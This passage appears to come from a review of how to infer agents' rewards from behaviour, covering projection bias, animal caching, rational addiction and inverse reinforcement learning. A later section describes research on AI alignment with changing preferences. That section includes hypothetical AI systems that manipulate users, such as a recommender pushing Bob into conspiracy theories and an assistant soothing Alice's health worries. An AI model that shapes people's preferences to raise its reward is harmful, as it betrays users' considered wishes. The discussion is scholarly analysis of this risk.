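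Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, found this pattern in orders of cold-weather items. They estimate that when it is 30°F colder on the day of the order, the customer is 3.95 percent more likely to return the item. The effect is modest, but it comes from real purchases by people who had lived through many winters.

Weather affects larger purchases too. *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015) found, in more than 40 million vehicle transactions, that purchases of convertibles and four-wheel-drives depend heavily on the weather at the time. None of the rational explanations it considered could account for the whole effect. Projection bias could, but so could salience, which means giving more weight to whatever stands out. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* similarly found that air conditioner sales rise on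 hot days. Buyers also searched less intensively on those days, which models of memory and attention can explain.

If the memory explanation is right, a hot day might remind people of a need they really have, so they would have no particular reason to regret the purchase. The returns that Conlin and colleagues studied are therefore better evidence of a prediction error than sales alone. They don't rule out salience, because cold weather could also make customers focus too much on a coat's warmth when they order.

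### Birds that store food for later

Researchers can test whether animals plan without relying on verbal reports. Some psychologists have argued that only humans can act on a need they don't currently feel, a claim known as the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

Western scrub-jays hide food and recover it later, and they temporarily lose interest in a food after eating a lot of it. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007), in *Western scrub-jays anticipate future needs independently of their current motivational state*, used this to make what some jays wanted while caching differ from what they would want at recovery. They fed the jays plenty of one food and then let them cache both that food and another. Before the jays recovered their caches, the researchers fed some of them the first food again and others the second. The jays fed the second food would want the first at recovery, even though they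 had little appetite for it while caching.

At first, the jays mostly cached the food they wanted at the time. On later trials, the jays whose wants would change by recovery shifted toward caching the food they would want then. A mode-bound planner would have no reason to store a food it didn't want at the time.

The main objection is that the birds changed their caching only after experience. When they recovered their first caches, they may have learned that hiding a certain food led to a reward, without anticipating any need. The delay between caching and recovery makes ordinary conditioning less likely, but a bird could still link the two if it remembered caching the food when it recovered it. A shift in the proportions of food cached is also ambiguous, because a bird can produce it by hiding less of the food it wants now and no more of the food it will want later.

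An experiment on the corridor mouse could reduce the problem of learning. The mouse would be taught, only while thirsty, that a light means the water port is about to close for two hours. The experimenter would then turn on the light when the mouse was nearly sated, a state in which it had never seen the light. An augmented-state planner should drink a little extra before the port closes, while a mode-bound planner in its home mode should ignore the warning. To check that the mouse isn't just responding to the light out of habit, the experimenter could also train it with a second light that signals a closure of only a few seconds.

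### Future prices and addiction

Economists can also test for anticipation by studying addiction, because smoking today changes how much a person will want to smoke tomorrow. Loewenstein and colleagues note that economists have long distinguished "rational habits" ($\alpha = 0$) from "myopic habits" ($\alpha = 1$). Becker and Murphy developed the rational-habits view in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). Their addict, like Stigler and Becker's far-sighted heroin user, has one stable utility function and looks ahead.

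A simplified version shows how to test this. Let $c_t$ be the amount a person smokes in year $t$ and $p_t$ the price. Suppose that the year's utility, after paying for the cigarettes, is

$$a\,c_t - \tfrac{b}{2}\,c_t^2 + k\,c_t\,c_{t-1} - p_t\,c_t$$

The term with $k$ makes smoking more rewarding to someone who smoked more last year. Maximizing the discounted sum of these utilities gives

$$c_t = \theta\,c_{t-1} + \gamma\theta\,c_{t+1} + \frac{a - p_t}{b}, \qquad \theta = \frac{k}{b}$$

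A myopic smoker doesn't consider how this year's smoking will affect next year's wants, so the term with $c_{t+1}$ disappears. A forward-looking smoker who expects cigarettes to cost more next year plans to smoke less then. A strong habit will therefore be worth less, so the smoker also has less reason to smoke now. Over a two-year horizon with $\theta = 0.4$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $b = 1$, an expected price rise of one unit next year cuts this year's smoking by 0.45 units, but has no effect on a myopic smoker this year. This test uses future prices to check for anticipation, whereas Chamberlain's test uses past prices to check for effects of past choices.

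*An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1994) applied the test to yearly cigarette sales in US states from 1955 to 1985. It used prices to isolate the changes in past and future consumption that didn't come from lasting tastes. Higher future consumption went with higher present consumption, as the theory predicts for forward-looking smokers. The paper estimated that a permanent price rise of 10 percent cuts smoking by about 4 percent in the short run and 7.5 percent in the long run, while the same rise for one year cuts it by only 3 percent.

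Their estimates also implied implausibly heavy discounting, equivalent to interest rates of more than 50 percent a year. One possible reason is projection bias, which in the simplified model multiplies the weight on next year's planned consumption by $1-\alpha$. A person with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.4$ would seem to have a discount factor of about 0.57. The state data may also be too limited to measure discounting well.

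A more serious problem is that the method finds addiction where there is none. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction*, applied it to aggregate data and found that milk, eggs and oranges looked rationally addictive.

Slowly drifting demand can produce this result. Suppose nobody has a milk habit, but the demand for milk in each year deviates from its average by 0.9 times the previous year's deviation, plus random noise. The best linear prediction of one year's consumption from the years before and after it gives each of them a weight of

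$$\frac{0.9}{1 + 0.9^2} \approx 0.50$$

A researcher who read these weights as $\theta$ and $\gamma\theta$ would conclude that milk drinkers have a strong habit and value next year as much as this year. Using prices avoids the mistake only if demand doesn't affect them. If a growing taste for milk also raises its price, next year's price partly reflects this year's taste. Auld and Grootendorst showed in simulations that the method tends to produce false evidence of addiction when consumption changes slowly and demand causes even a small part of the variation in prices.

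Their result greatly weakens the evidence that smokers look ahead, but it doesn't show that they are myopic. Tax increases that legislators have passed but not yet imposed provide a better test, because smokers can learn of the price rise in advance. Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, used such increases with monthly data and found evidence that smokers are forward-looking. They also argued that people with self-control problems can respond to future prices, so looking ahead doesn't guarantee that smokers will keep to their plans.

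### When an agent fails to prepare

A person who leaves the water bottle at home may still have a single reward. Even at $\alpha = 1$, the person in Loewenstein and colleagues' model has one unchanging utility function, $u(c,z)$, but mispredicts its future values. A failure to prepare is therefore evidence about how someone plans, and only indirectly about how many rewards they have.

A person who plans correctly but discounts heavily may also leave the bottle behind. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an expected gain of 4 that arrives 14 steps later is worth 0.92 now, less than the penalty for carrying the bottle. A person who thought the chance of thirst was below 20 percent would also leave it, however well they planned.

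Varying how thirsty people are now can separate these explanations from projection bias. An unbiased planner should make the same choice whether thirsty or sated now, as long as the chance of later thirst and the effort of carrying the bottle are the same. Impatience affects both choices equally. If people with the same beliefs about later thirst carry the bottle more often when they are already thirsty, their present thirst is influencing how they value the future. Read and van Leeuwen made this comparison with hunger.

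Successful preparation doesn't rule out switching rewards either. If an observer gives the sated mode its own reward for carrying a bottle, a mode-bound planner will carry one. To prevent this, the observer has to assume in advance that a sated person wants water only for later use. The observer can then tell the person that fountains line the route. A planner who wanted the bottle for later should now leave it behind, while one who finds carrying it rewarding in itself should still take it.

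## What each account predicts in a new environment

Adding fountains along a route changes how useful it is for a walker to carry a bottle, but not how much the walker enjoys a drink. To predict the walker's behavior, an observer has to know which parts of the old model still hold. The economist Robert Lucas, whom Cao and colleagues cite, made this point about government policy in 1976, arguing that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a pattern fitted under one policy may fail under the next.

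Models that fit the same record can diverge in a new environment because each holds something different fixed:

- A switching-reward model carries over the reward for each mode and the rule for switching between modes.
- A model with one fixed reward carries over that reward and the law of motion of the need or belief, meaning how thirst rises and falls or how the mouse revises its beliefs.
- A reward machine carries over its nodes, its rewards and its event labels, so it predicts nothing in a new place until someone labels the place.
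- A habit model carries over the habit's strength and how it forms and fades.

The transition probabilities come from the new environment.

### A slower port, then a second one

Suppose the corridor mouse makes a round trip every two minutes and the port refills 90 seconds after each drop, so the mouse finds water on every visit. The experimenter then lengthens the refill time to ten minutes. At its old pace, the mouse would find the port empty on four out of five visits. After the mouse has had several sessions to adjust, the experimenter opens a second port in cell 2, next to home, with the same ten-minute refill time.

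A switching model's predictions depend on what ends the water mode. If arriving at cell 5 ends it, the mouse will keep shuttling every two minutes, usually finding no water. If drinking ends it, the mouse will wait at the empty port. We can't tell which is right from the original sessions, because the mouse drank every time it arrived. The mouse will run past the new second port if the water reward is attached to cell 5, but will stop there if the reward is attached to water.

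The same two questions apply to a reward machine's event labels. For example, the event "water" could mean reaching cell 5 or swallowing a drop.

On the thirst account, the mouse wants water in any environment. It used to get 30 drops an hour and can now get at most six, so it will be thirstier than in any of the original sessions. Once it has learned the new delay, it should return to the port about when a drop is due. How quickly it learns depends on its beliefs about how ports can change, which it had no reason to revise while the port was reliable.

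| Account | Ten-minute refill | Second port | Facts missing from the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching reward, with arrival ending the water mode | Keeps shuttling every two minutes | Runs past it to cell 5 | Whether arriving or drinking ends the mode, and whether the reward belongs to the place or to water |
| Fixed reward that depends on thirst | Returns when a drop is due | Drinks from both ports, often on one trip | The value of a drop at greater thirst, and how fast the mouse learns the delay |
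| Reward machine, with drinking as the event | Stays near the port until it has drunk | Goes home after each drink, even if the other port is full | Whether the event is arriving or drinking |
| Habit of keeping direction | Keeps shuttling | Runs past it | Whether the habit fades when trips bring no water |

Every row needs at least one missing fact. The habit model can do without it only by assuming that the habit's strength never changes.

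The slower refill alone doesn't distinguish switching on arrival from habit, but the second port can distinguish thirst from the reward machine if both ports are full. After drinking in cell 2, a very thirsty mouse should go on to cell 5 for another drop, while a mouse that wants one drink per trip should return home before drinking again.

A reward that builds in the port's old delay can also lead to wrong predictions when the port changes. Ke and colleagues rewarded their simulated agent for reaching the water from elsewhere or for leaving it, but not for staying, to match a port that gives water once per visit. If an observer used this reward for a port that flows freely, the predicted mouse would still leave after one drink.

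### Why a reward that fits can still fail

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities being considered. A reward that fits behavior in one environment isn't necessarily disentangled.

Suppose a box has two levers. The left lever opens a chamber with water and the right lever opens an empty one, and afterwards the mouse returns to the levers. It presses left 95 percent of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, two rewards fit equally well:

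- The water chamber is worth $3.27\lambda$ more than the empty one, and the levers are worth nothing in themselves.
- Pressing left is worth $\lambda \log 0.95$, pressing right is worth $\lambda \log 0.05$, and the chambers are worth nothing.

If the experimenter swaps the chambers and the mouse learns the new arrangement, the first reward predicts that the mouse will press right 95 percent of the time, while the second predicts that it will keep pressing left.

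The general case works the same way. Any reward that fits the old policy $\pi$ comes with its own long-run values $v$ over states. Let $p$ be the old transition probabilities and $\tilde p$ the new ones. After removing the shaping terms that can't affect choices in the new environment, the reward that the observer carries over is equivalent to

$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[\tilde p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, v(s')$$

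The first term alone would reproduce the old policy, so any predicted change comes from the second term, which depends on $v$. The old policy doesn't determine $v$. Setting $v = 0$ gives the logarithmic reward, which predicts the same behavior in every environment, as a fixed habit does. In the lever box, the first reward makes the water chamber worth $3.27\lambda$ more than the empty one. Swapping the chambers then lowers the value of pressing left by $2.94\lambda$ and raises the value of pressing right by the same amount, which reverses the preference.

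Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward inferred in one environment works approximately in others whose transition probabilities are close enough. Reversing the levers changes those probabilities a lot, so this result doesn't guarantee that the reward will transfer.

### Watching the agent in several environments

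An observer who also watches the mouse after the swap can rule out one of the two rewards. Amin and Singh developed this idea in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where an experimenter chooses a sequence of environments and observes the agent's best policy in each. They assume the agent has one fixed reward that depends only on the state. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh extended the approach to a series of tasks, aiming to predict behavior in new ones.

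For rewards that can also depend on the action, *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for two environments that an observer can run before collecting any behavior. Each environment has its own unknown $v$, with one value per state. The reward must be the same in both environments, which gives one equation for every state and action. The coefficients of these equations form a matrix that depends only on the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2|S| - 1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states.

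Passing the rank test isn't enough when the observer has limited data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with two environments that pass the test but in which the agent's actions have almost no effect. The agent is rewarded for being in state 1, but it has so little control that it acts almost at random. An agent penalized for being in state 1 would behave nearly the same way, so a reward with the wrong sign fits both records almost perfectly. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1. With their reward of 1 for that state, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, the agent stays 66 percent of the time under the true reward, while the reversed reward predicts 36 percent.

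Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the environments are by an angle $\theta$ between the sets of reward changes that each leaves undetected. Their bound on the error in a new environment is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the error of fit in the observed environments. At an angle of 10 degrees, the bound is about 33 times larger than at 60 degrees. They also inferred rewards from simulated agents on two windy grids, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. When the winds were stronger, and the two grids therefore differed more, the rewards worked better under a south wind.

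Behavior in some environments gives more information about the reward than behavior in others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where a reward learned in the first also works in the second, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first. The same is true of the corridor if the reward depends only on the cell. A reward learned where the mouse can stay at a wall also works where the walls force it to turn around, but a reward learned with forced turns can fail where the mouse can stay, because forced turns make it impossible to compare the rewards of odd cells with those of even cells.

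In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of environments matters. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from sets of ten simulated environments, then tested it in 1,000 new ones. The environments in the "uniform" sets all differed from one another to a similar degree, while some in the "mixed" sets were much more alike than others. Each score is the loss of true value in the worst new environment, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

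| Method | Uniform sets | Mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Copy behavior from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Infer a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Infer a reward from ten environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer a reward from environments chosen for what they would reveal | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward inferred from a single environment did worse than copying the agent. Using several environments helped a lot in the uniform sets, but in the mixed sets most of the gain came from choosing the environments well.

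The most informative environments were sometimes ones in which the agent could not succeed. In the maze experiments by Villin and colleagues, the method often chose mazes with every goal blocked. If the agent then wandered evenly, the observer learned that the remaining places were equally rewarding. An experimenter could close the corridor's port for the same reason. If the mouse still preferred cell 4 to cell 2 after learning that no water would come, it would have some reason other than water.

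### When part of the state is hidden or drifts on its own

These results assume that the observer records the full state. If the observer doesn't record thirst, the mouse may seem to value cell 5 more under the slower refill only because it is thirstier. There may then be no fixed reward over locations alone that fits both sets of sessions, even if the mouse has a fixed reward over location and thirst.

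Recording everything still doesn't determine the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some variable $z$ evolves regardless of what the agent does or where it is, no number of environments can identify the reward, even up to a constant. An observer can add any function $f(z)$ to the reward, and the agent's total changes by

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t f(z_t)$$

The agent can't influence this sum, so it has no reason to act differently.

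A mode that drifts on its own is a variable of this kind. Even if the observer could see it, watching the mouse in a hundred corridors wouldn't show whether the mouse is better off in its water mode or its home mode. This doesn't affect predictions as long as the mouse can't influence its mode. But if the experimenter offers salty food that triggers the water mode, a mouse that plans for its future modes would need to compare them, and the earlier corridors provide no evidence about that comparison. The theorem doesn't apply to thirst that falls when the mouse drinks, because the mouse's actions affect it.

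An observer can sometimes predict behavior without identifying the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can predict the agent's behavior in a new environment if watching the agent there would not narrow the possible rewards any further. On a grid with changing wind, demonstrations under four different wind patterns were enough to predict the best policy under any other pattern. Rolland and colleagues suspect the number is four because the wind can blow in four directions.

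Restricting the form of the reward also helps to identify it. In a model of a firm whose productivity varies on its own, two environments were not enough to determine the reward. The reward became fully determined once Rolland and colleagues assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, existing capital and investment. For the mouse, a similar restriction would be to require that the value of a drink follow from the thirst it removes.

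### The cost of a richer state

Adding history to the state gives the observer more to estimate. Ke and colleagues' two-place model of the labyrinth has 16,129 augmented states, each a pair of nodes, but only 379 can occur because the mouse either stays where it is or moves to a neighboring node. The maze is a tree with 127 nodes and 126 connections, which allows 127 ways to stay put and 252 moves between neighbors.

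| Places in the history | Augmented states | Possible histories | Average visits in the data used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 127 | 750 |
| 2 | 16,129 | 379 | 251 |
| 4 | About 260 million | 4,249 | 22 |

The last column shows the roughly 95,000 moves in 80 percent of the data divided by the number of possible histories. The mice didn't visit all parts of the maze equally, so many histories are much rarer than the average. With ten places, there would be millions of possible histories, and the mice could have produced only a small fraction of them. A new passage between two branches would also create histories that the mice had never experienced.

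The simplest two-mode model of the corridor has only four parameters: the size of each reward and the chance of switching at each end. An observer can estimate these well from a few hundred moves. If the mouse heads for its current goal on 95 percent of 200 passes, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. That standard error covers only sampling error in the old environment. Because the model's state leaves out recent outcomes, it would predict the same 95 percent, with the same apparent precision, for a mouse that had found the port empty four times in a row, and that prediction could be wrong.

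The observer could instead add the number of minutes since the last drink and fit a separate reward for each minute. In the original sessions the mouse drank every two minutes, so the record has no data on a mouse that has waited eight minutes. This model fits the old sessions at least as well as the simpler one but gives no prediction for the new ones. A recurrent network such as the one in PRISM, which has about 50,000 parameters, would produce a prediction, but the observer could not check it against the original record.

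An account can predict unseen cases if it has a rule that connects them to familiar ones. With the exponents used earlier in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, and thirst as the only need, a drink that removes one unit of thirst is worth 3 at a deficit of 2 and 15 at a deficit of 8. Another rule could give the same value at a deficit of 2 but level off at slightly larger deficits. Both might fit the original sessions, but the ten-minute sessions could show which was wrong.

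Finding the moments when rewards switch can also take a lot of data. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that finds the smallest number of switches consistent with an agent's policy. They tested it on a simulated 5-by-5 grid where each combination of cell and action had its own reward, and all the rewards changed five times in each 50-step run. With 200,000 runs, the method found an average of 1.1 switches. It needed eight million runs to recover all five reliably. Finding switches between simpler rewards might take far less data, but the labyrinth study had only 238 trajectories.

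### Has anyone tested transfer?

Apparently no one has fitted a switching model or a reward machine to an animal's behavior and then tested its predictions after changing the environment's transitions. Sheng et al. describe reward functions as "transferable across dynamics," but they test PRISM only in the environments its data came from. Ke et al. and Topper et al. test their models the same way.

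The closest test comes from simulations by Shehab and colleagues. In a second experiment, an agent's rewards for home and water drifted over time. The researchers inferred the rewards on an open grid, then predicted the agent's behavior on one grid with barriers and another with "sticky" cells, where any action left the agent in place 80 percent of the time. They scored the predictions by log-likelihood, where values closer to zero are better.

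| Basis for prediction | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | -1.250 | -1.222 |
| Reward from their method | -1.252 | -1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | -1.285 | -1.302 |
| Reward from Ashwood and colleagues' drifting model | -1.355 | -1.278 |
| One reward that never changes | -1.324 | -1.328 |

Their method closed 94 percent of the gap between the old policy and the true reward on the grid with barriers, and 73 percent on the sticky grid. The unchanging reward did worse than the old policy on both grids, and the drifting model did worse on one. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because Ashwood and colleagues' method scaled poorly and received far fewer demonstrations.

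This shows that a time-varying reward can transfer, but it doesn't test the main difficulty of the switching account. The weights on home and water followed the clock, so a barrier on the way to the water couldn't delay the change of goal. A real mouse might keep wanting water until it got there. Testing that would require a switching rule that responds to the mouse's location or to drinking.

In *FORM* (2025), artificial agents learned a reward machine for visiting every yellow checkpoint and then going to a destination. The machine still applied when the number of checkpoints rose from two to four and then six, because its labels referred to all yellow checkpoints and not to particular places. A single policy trained with the machine failed in the new environments, while a group of agents with separate policies succeeded. Because these agents learned by acting and receiving rewards, the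 result doesn't show that an observer could infer a transferable machine by watching them.

The ten-minute refill would test the accounts directly. Researchers could fit every account to sessions with the 90-second port, hold the labels and switching rules fixed, and publish the predictions before changing the delay. The comparison should include the old policy, since several inferred rewards in these simulations gave worse predictions than assuming the agent would behave as before.

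## What each account says a person values

An observer who can predict what someone will do may still not know how to help them. Suppose Alice orders healthy food every morning and fast food every night, and a friend offers to cook her dinner. Each account of the corridor mouse can also be applied to Alice, and what the friend should do depends on which one is right.

| Account | What Alice's orders express | What the friend should cook |
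|---|---|---|
| Switching reward | Two goals, health in the morning and fast food at night | Depends on which goal has authority over dinner |
| Fixed reward that depends on hunger | One goal, such as eating the right amount for how hungry she is | Something filling if she is hungry, which need not be fast food |
| Habit | A routine that needn't reflect any goal | Whatever she likes once something interrupts the routine |
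| Reward that depends on history | A goal about the whole day, such as a treat after eating well | Fast food if she ate well earlier, healthy food if she didn't |

The orders don't conflict by themselves, because breakfast and dinner are different meals. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a harder case. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food, so both requests concern the same dinner.

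Her request for refusals also makes it less likely that her goal is a treat after a healthy day, since she would then have no reason to forbid it. If Alice orders fast food out of habit, her morning request is probably the better guide to what she wants. If hunger explains the change, projection bias may have led her to ask for more restraint than she would want when hungry. If she has two goals, the assistant has to decide which should take priority.

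### Comparing rewards across modes

The assistant could try to find out which goal matters more to Alice. A fitted switching model assigns numbers to both, so it is tempting to compare them directly. But the zero point of each mode's reward is arbitrary. Suppose an observer adds a constant $c_z$ to every reward in mode $z$. For a mode-bound planner, the long-run values in that mode become

$$Q_z(s,a) + \frac{c_z}{1-\gamma}$$

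Every action gains the same amount, so the soft-optimal policy doesn't change. For an augmented-state planner, the constants don't affect her choices if the mode drifts on its own, as with the mouse earlier. But if her actions affect how long she spends in each mode, the constants can change what she does.

Suppose Alice will crave fast food at dinner with probability 0.8, and an afternoon snack would lower this to 0.2. She is in her healthy mode now and doesn't want the snack, which has a reward of -1. At dinner, a salad is worth 3 to her in the healthy mode and a burger is worth 5 in the craving mode. Ignoring discounting, her expected totals are:

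| Rewards in the craving mode | Skip the snack | Eat the snack |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| All lowered by 5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

An augmented-state planner skips the snack in the first row and eats it in the second. Her dinner orders are the same in both rows, because the difference between a burger and a salad within each mode hasn't changed. A mode-bound planner skips the snack in both rows, because she considers only its reward of -1.

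The main switching models with discrete modes assume mode-bound planning, so adding constants to their reward maps doesn't change how well they fit the data. The maps therefore can't show which mode is better to be in. If Alice does plan for her modes, her decision about the snack is some evidence of how she compares them, provided the observer knows how much she dislikes the snack itself. But it is only evidence of how she compares them in the afternoon, while she is in the healthy mode, and she might compare them differently at night.

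The size of a unit is also uncertain. If Alice picks the burger over the salad on 88 percent of nights, the soft-optimal rule implies that the burger's long-run value is higher by $2\lambda$, which is 2 units if $\lambda = 1$ and 6 if $\lambda = 3$. An observer can put both modes on one scale by using the same $\lambda$ for each, but this assumes that she chooses equally carefully in both. If cravings make her more erratic, the observer will underestimate how strongly she wants the burger.

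*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) examines the same problem for a person whose values change over a lifetime. Pettigrew treats the person at different times as different selves and compares utility to temperature, whose scale needs both a zero and a unit. If the same selves will exist whatever the person chooses, a common unit is enough, because moving one self's zero raises or lowers every option equally. If the choice affects which selves will exist, as Alice's snack does, the selves also need a common zero.

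A simple way to put different selves' utilities on one scale would be to give each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects that a man who kept imagining ever worse tortures would then count as valuing a lemon ice cream more and more, because each new torture would be assigned 0 and raise the utility of every outcome between it and the best.

Pettigrew's own solution relies on people comparing differences in how strongly they desire things. To apply it to meals, suppose that in the morning Alice values a salad at 10, soup at 7 and a burger at 4. She judges that by night her desire for a burger has risen by as much as she preferred salad to a burger that morning, which is 6. She also judges that her desire for salad has fallen by as much as she preferred salad to soup, which is 3. Night Alice therefore values a burger at 10 and a salad at 7, on the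 same scale as morning Alice. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such judgments. But they require Alice to compare her desires across time, and her orders don't contain that information.

### When a helper can change what someone wants

The comparison matters in practice if the assistant can influence Alice's modes. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to maximize her future satisfaction by soothing her worries about health, because this works better than encouraging healthy habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

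They study such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which consists of:

- states $s$ and actions $a$, where the actions are now the AI system's;
- cognitive states $\theta$, which include anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- transition probabilities $p(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$, so the system's actions can change the person as well as the surroundings;
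- a reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ for each cognitive state.

Formally, $\theta$ resembles the mode of a switching model, but each $R_\theta$ can also assign reward to what happens while the person is in some other cognitive state. For example, morning Alice has a view about what night Alice should eat. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

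In the main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob's original self values each exposure at -100 and the system doing nothing at 10. After one exposure he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who values further exposure at 100 and the system doing nothing at -100. If the system ever stops exposing him, he returns to his original self.

Real-time reward, as Carroll and colleagues call it, scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Over two steps, influencing him earns $-100 + 100 = 0$, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. Over three or more steps, the system therefore maximizes this reward by turning him into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him that way. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that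 moment.

This result depends on comparing the two Bobs' rewards. If we subtract 100 from both of the conspiracy theorist's rewards, he still prefers exposure by 200 points, but the system should then leave Bob alone however long the interaction lasts. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real-time reward requires such comparisons. They add that the original Bob could try to protect himself by reporting a larger penalty, but the conspiracy theorist could then report a larger reward, and neither would have a reason to stop.

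Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts using the system before he believes the conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, the highest-scoring policy keeps exposing him to them, and if he loses interest, it draws him back in against his wishes at the time. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he would still want that content.

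A system that serves a person's initial preferences can also change the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and gets a reward of -10 per step, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

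Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find flaws in all of them.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so influencing Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks preferences in and can make later selves miserable |
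| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait |
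| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| Unambiguous improvement | All sets the person could have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

For Bob, the last objective allows the system to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either build very cautious systems or make difficult judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain hopeful because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even with no general theory of how to do so.

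### Why adding the preference to the state doesn't help

Adding the mode to the state turned a switching agent's rewards into a single fixed one. Adding Bob's preferences to the state also gives him one reward function that never changes, but Carroll and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve his problem, because the move can be read in two ways. On the first reading, each step counts as the person evaluates it at that step. This is the same as real-time reward, under which the system should still turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. On the second, the augmented state only records which preferences Bob has and leaves open how to score each step, so someone still has to decide whose evaluation counts.

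They also prove that every way of scoring whole histories has a matching MDP with one fixed reward, as long as the state includes the full history. One fixed reward gives higher scores to histories in which the original Bob prevails, and another does the same for the conspiracy theorist. The existence of a fixed reward therefore can't be a reason to favor either.

The numbers in the model don't determine what a person values either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has the energy she is glad of the nudges, and wants them even for times when she is tired. Her states, transitions and rewards are the same as Bob's. Many people would side with the original Bob but with the energized Diana, and no rule based only on those numbers can match both judgments.

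### When a change is only a change of circumstance

Some changes don't seem to raise a question of authority. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Monday but will prefer dark chocolate ice cream by Friday. On Monday, this person should order chocolate for Friday. All week, they value the pleasure of eating, and only the flavor that provides it changes. He compares this to exchange rates. If £10 buys more than $10 on Monday but less on Friday, someone who wants pounds on Monday and dollars on Friday wants purchasing power on both days.

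He also describes his brother, who refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it. The brother's reasoning is absurd because broccoli would no longer taste bad to him. If Alice's evening order is like this, the friend should cook for the appetite she will have at dinner and ignore her lack of it in the morning. This is the best case for the hunger account, and it extends the idea of stable tastes to what is good for a person. Carroll and colleagues likewise think becoming full generally shouldn't count as a change of reward.

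Pettigrew accepts this reasoning for ice cream but not for deeper changes. He imagines Aneri choosing between jobs as a conservation officer and a police officer. The conservation job suits her present values fairly well. The police job would frustrate her as she is now, but it would gradually make her value conformity much more, and would then suit her slightly better than the conservation job does today.

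The claim that only Aneri's circumstances would change requires something she values throughout. The obvious candidate is getting what she endorses at the time. If that is what she values, she should join the police, and she should also accept any change of values, however drastic, that leaves her slightly better satisfied. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if you were that willing to give it up. His objection also applies to real-time reward, which would recommend the police job for the same reason.

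In another of Pettigrew's examples, Chinara wants to have written a novel. She doesn't much care for writing, and she expects to stop caring about the achievement once the book is finished. She would never have what she wants at the time she wants it, so this view gives her no reason to write. Yet it seems rational for her to work toward something she cares about. A defender could revise the view so that each of her selves judges her whole life instead of only its own moment. Pettigrew doesn't object to this revision, but it makes the view a version of his own, in which values do change and a decision combines them.

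Whether Alice is more like the ice cream eater or Aneri depends on why she asked the assistant to refuse. If she failed to imagine being hungry, an accurate reminder of how hungry she would be should lead her to withdraw the request. If she would still make the request after that reminder, she wants her health to count at dinner even when she craves something else, and treating the craving as just a circumstance would leave out that wish.

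### How finely to tell outcomes apart

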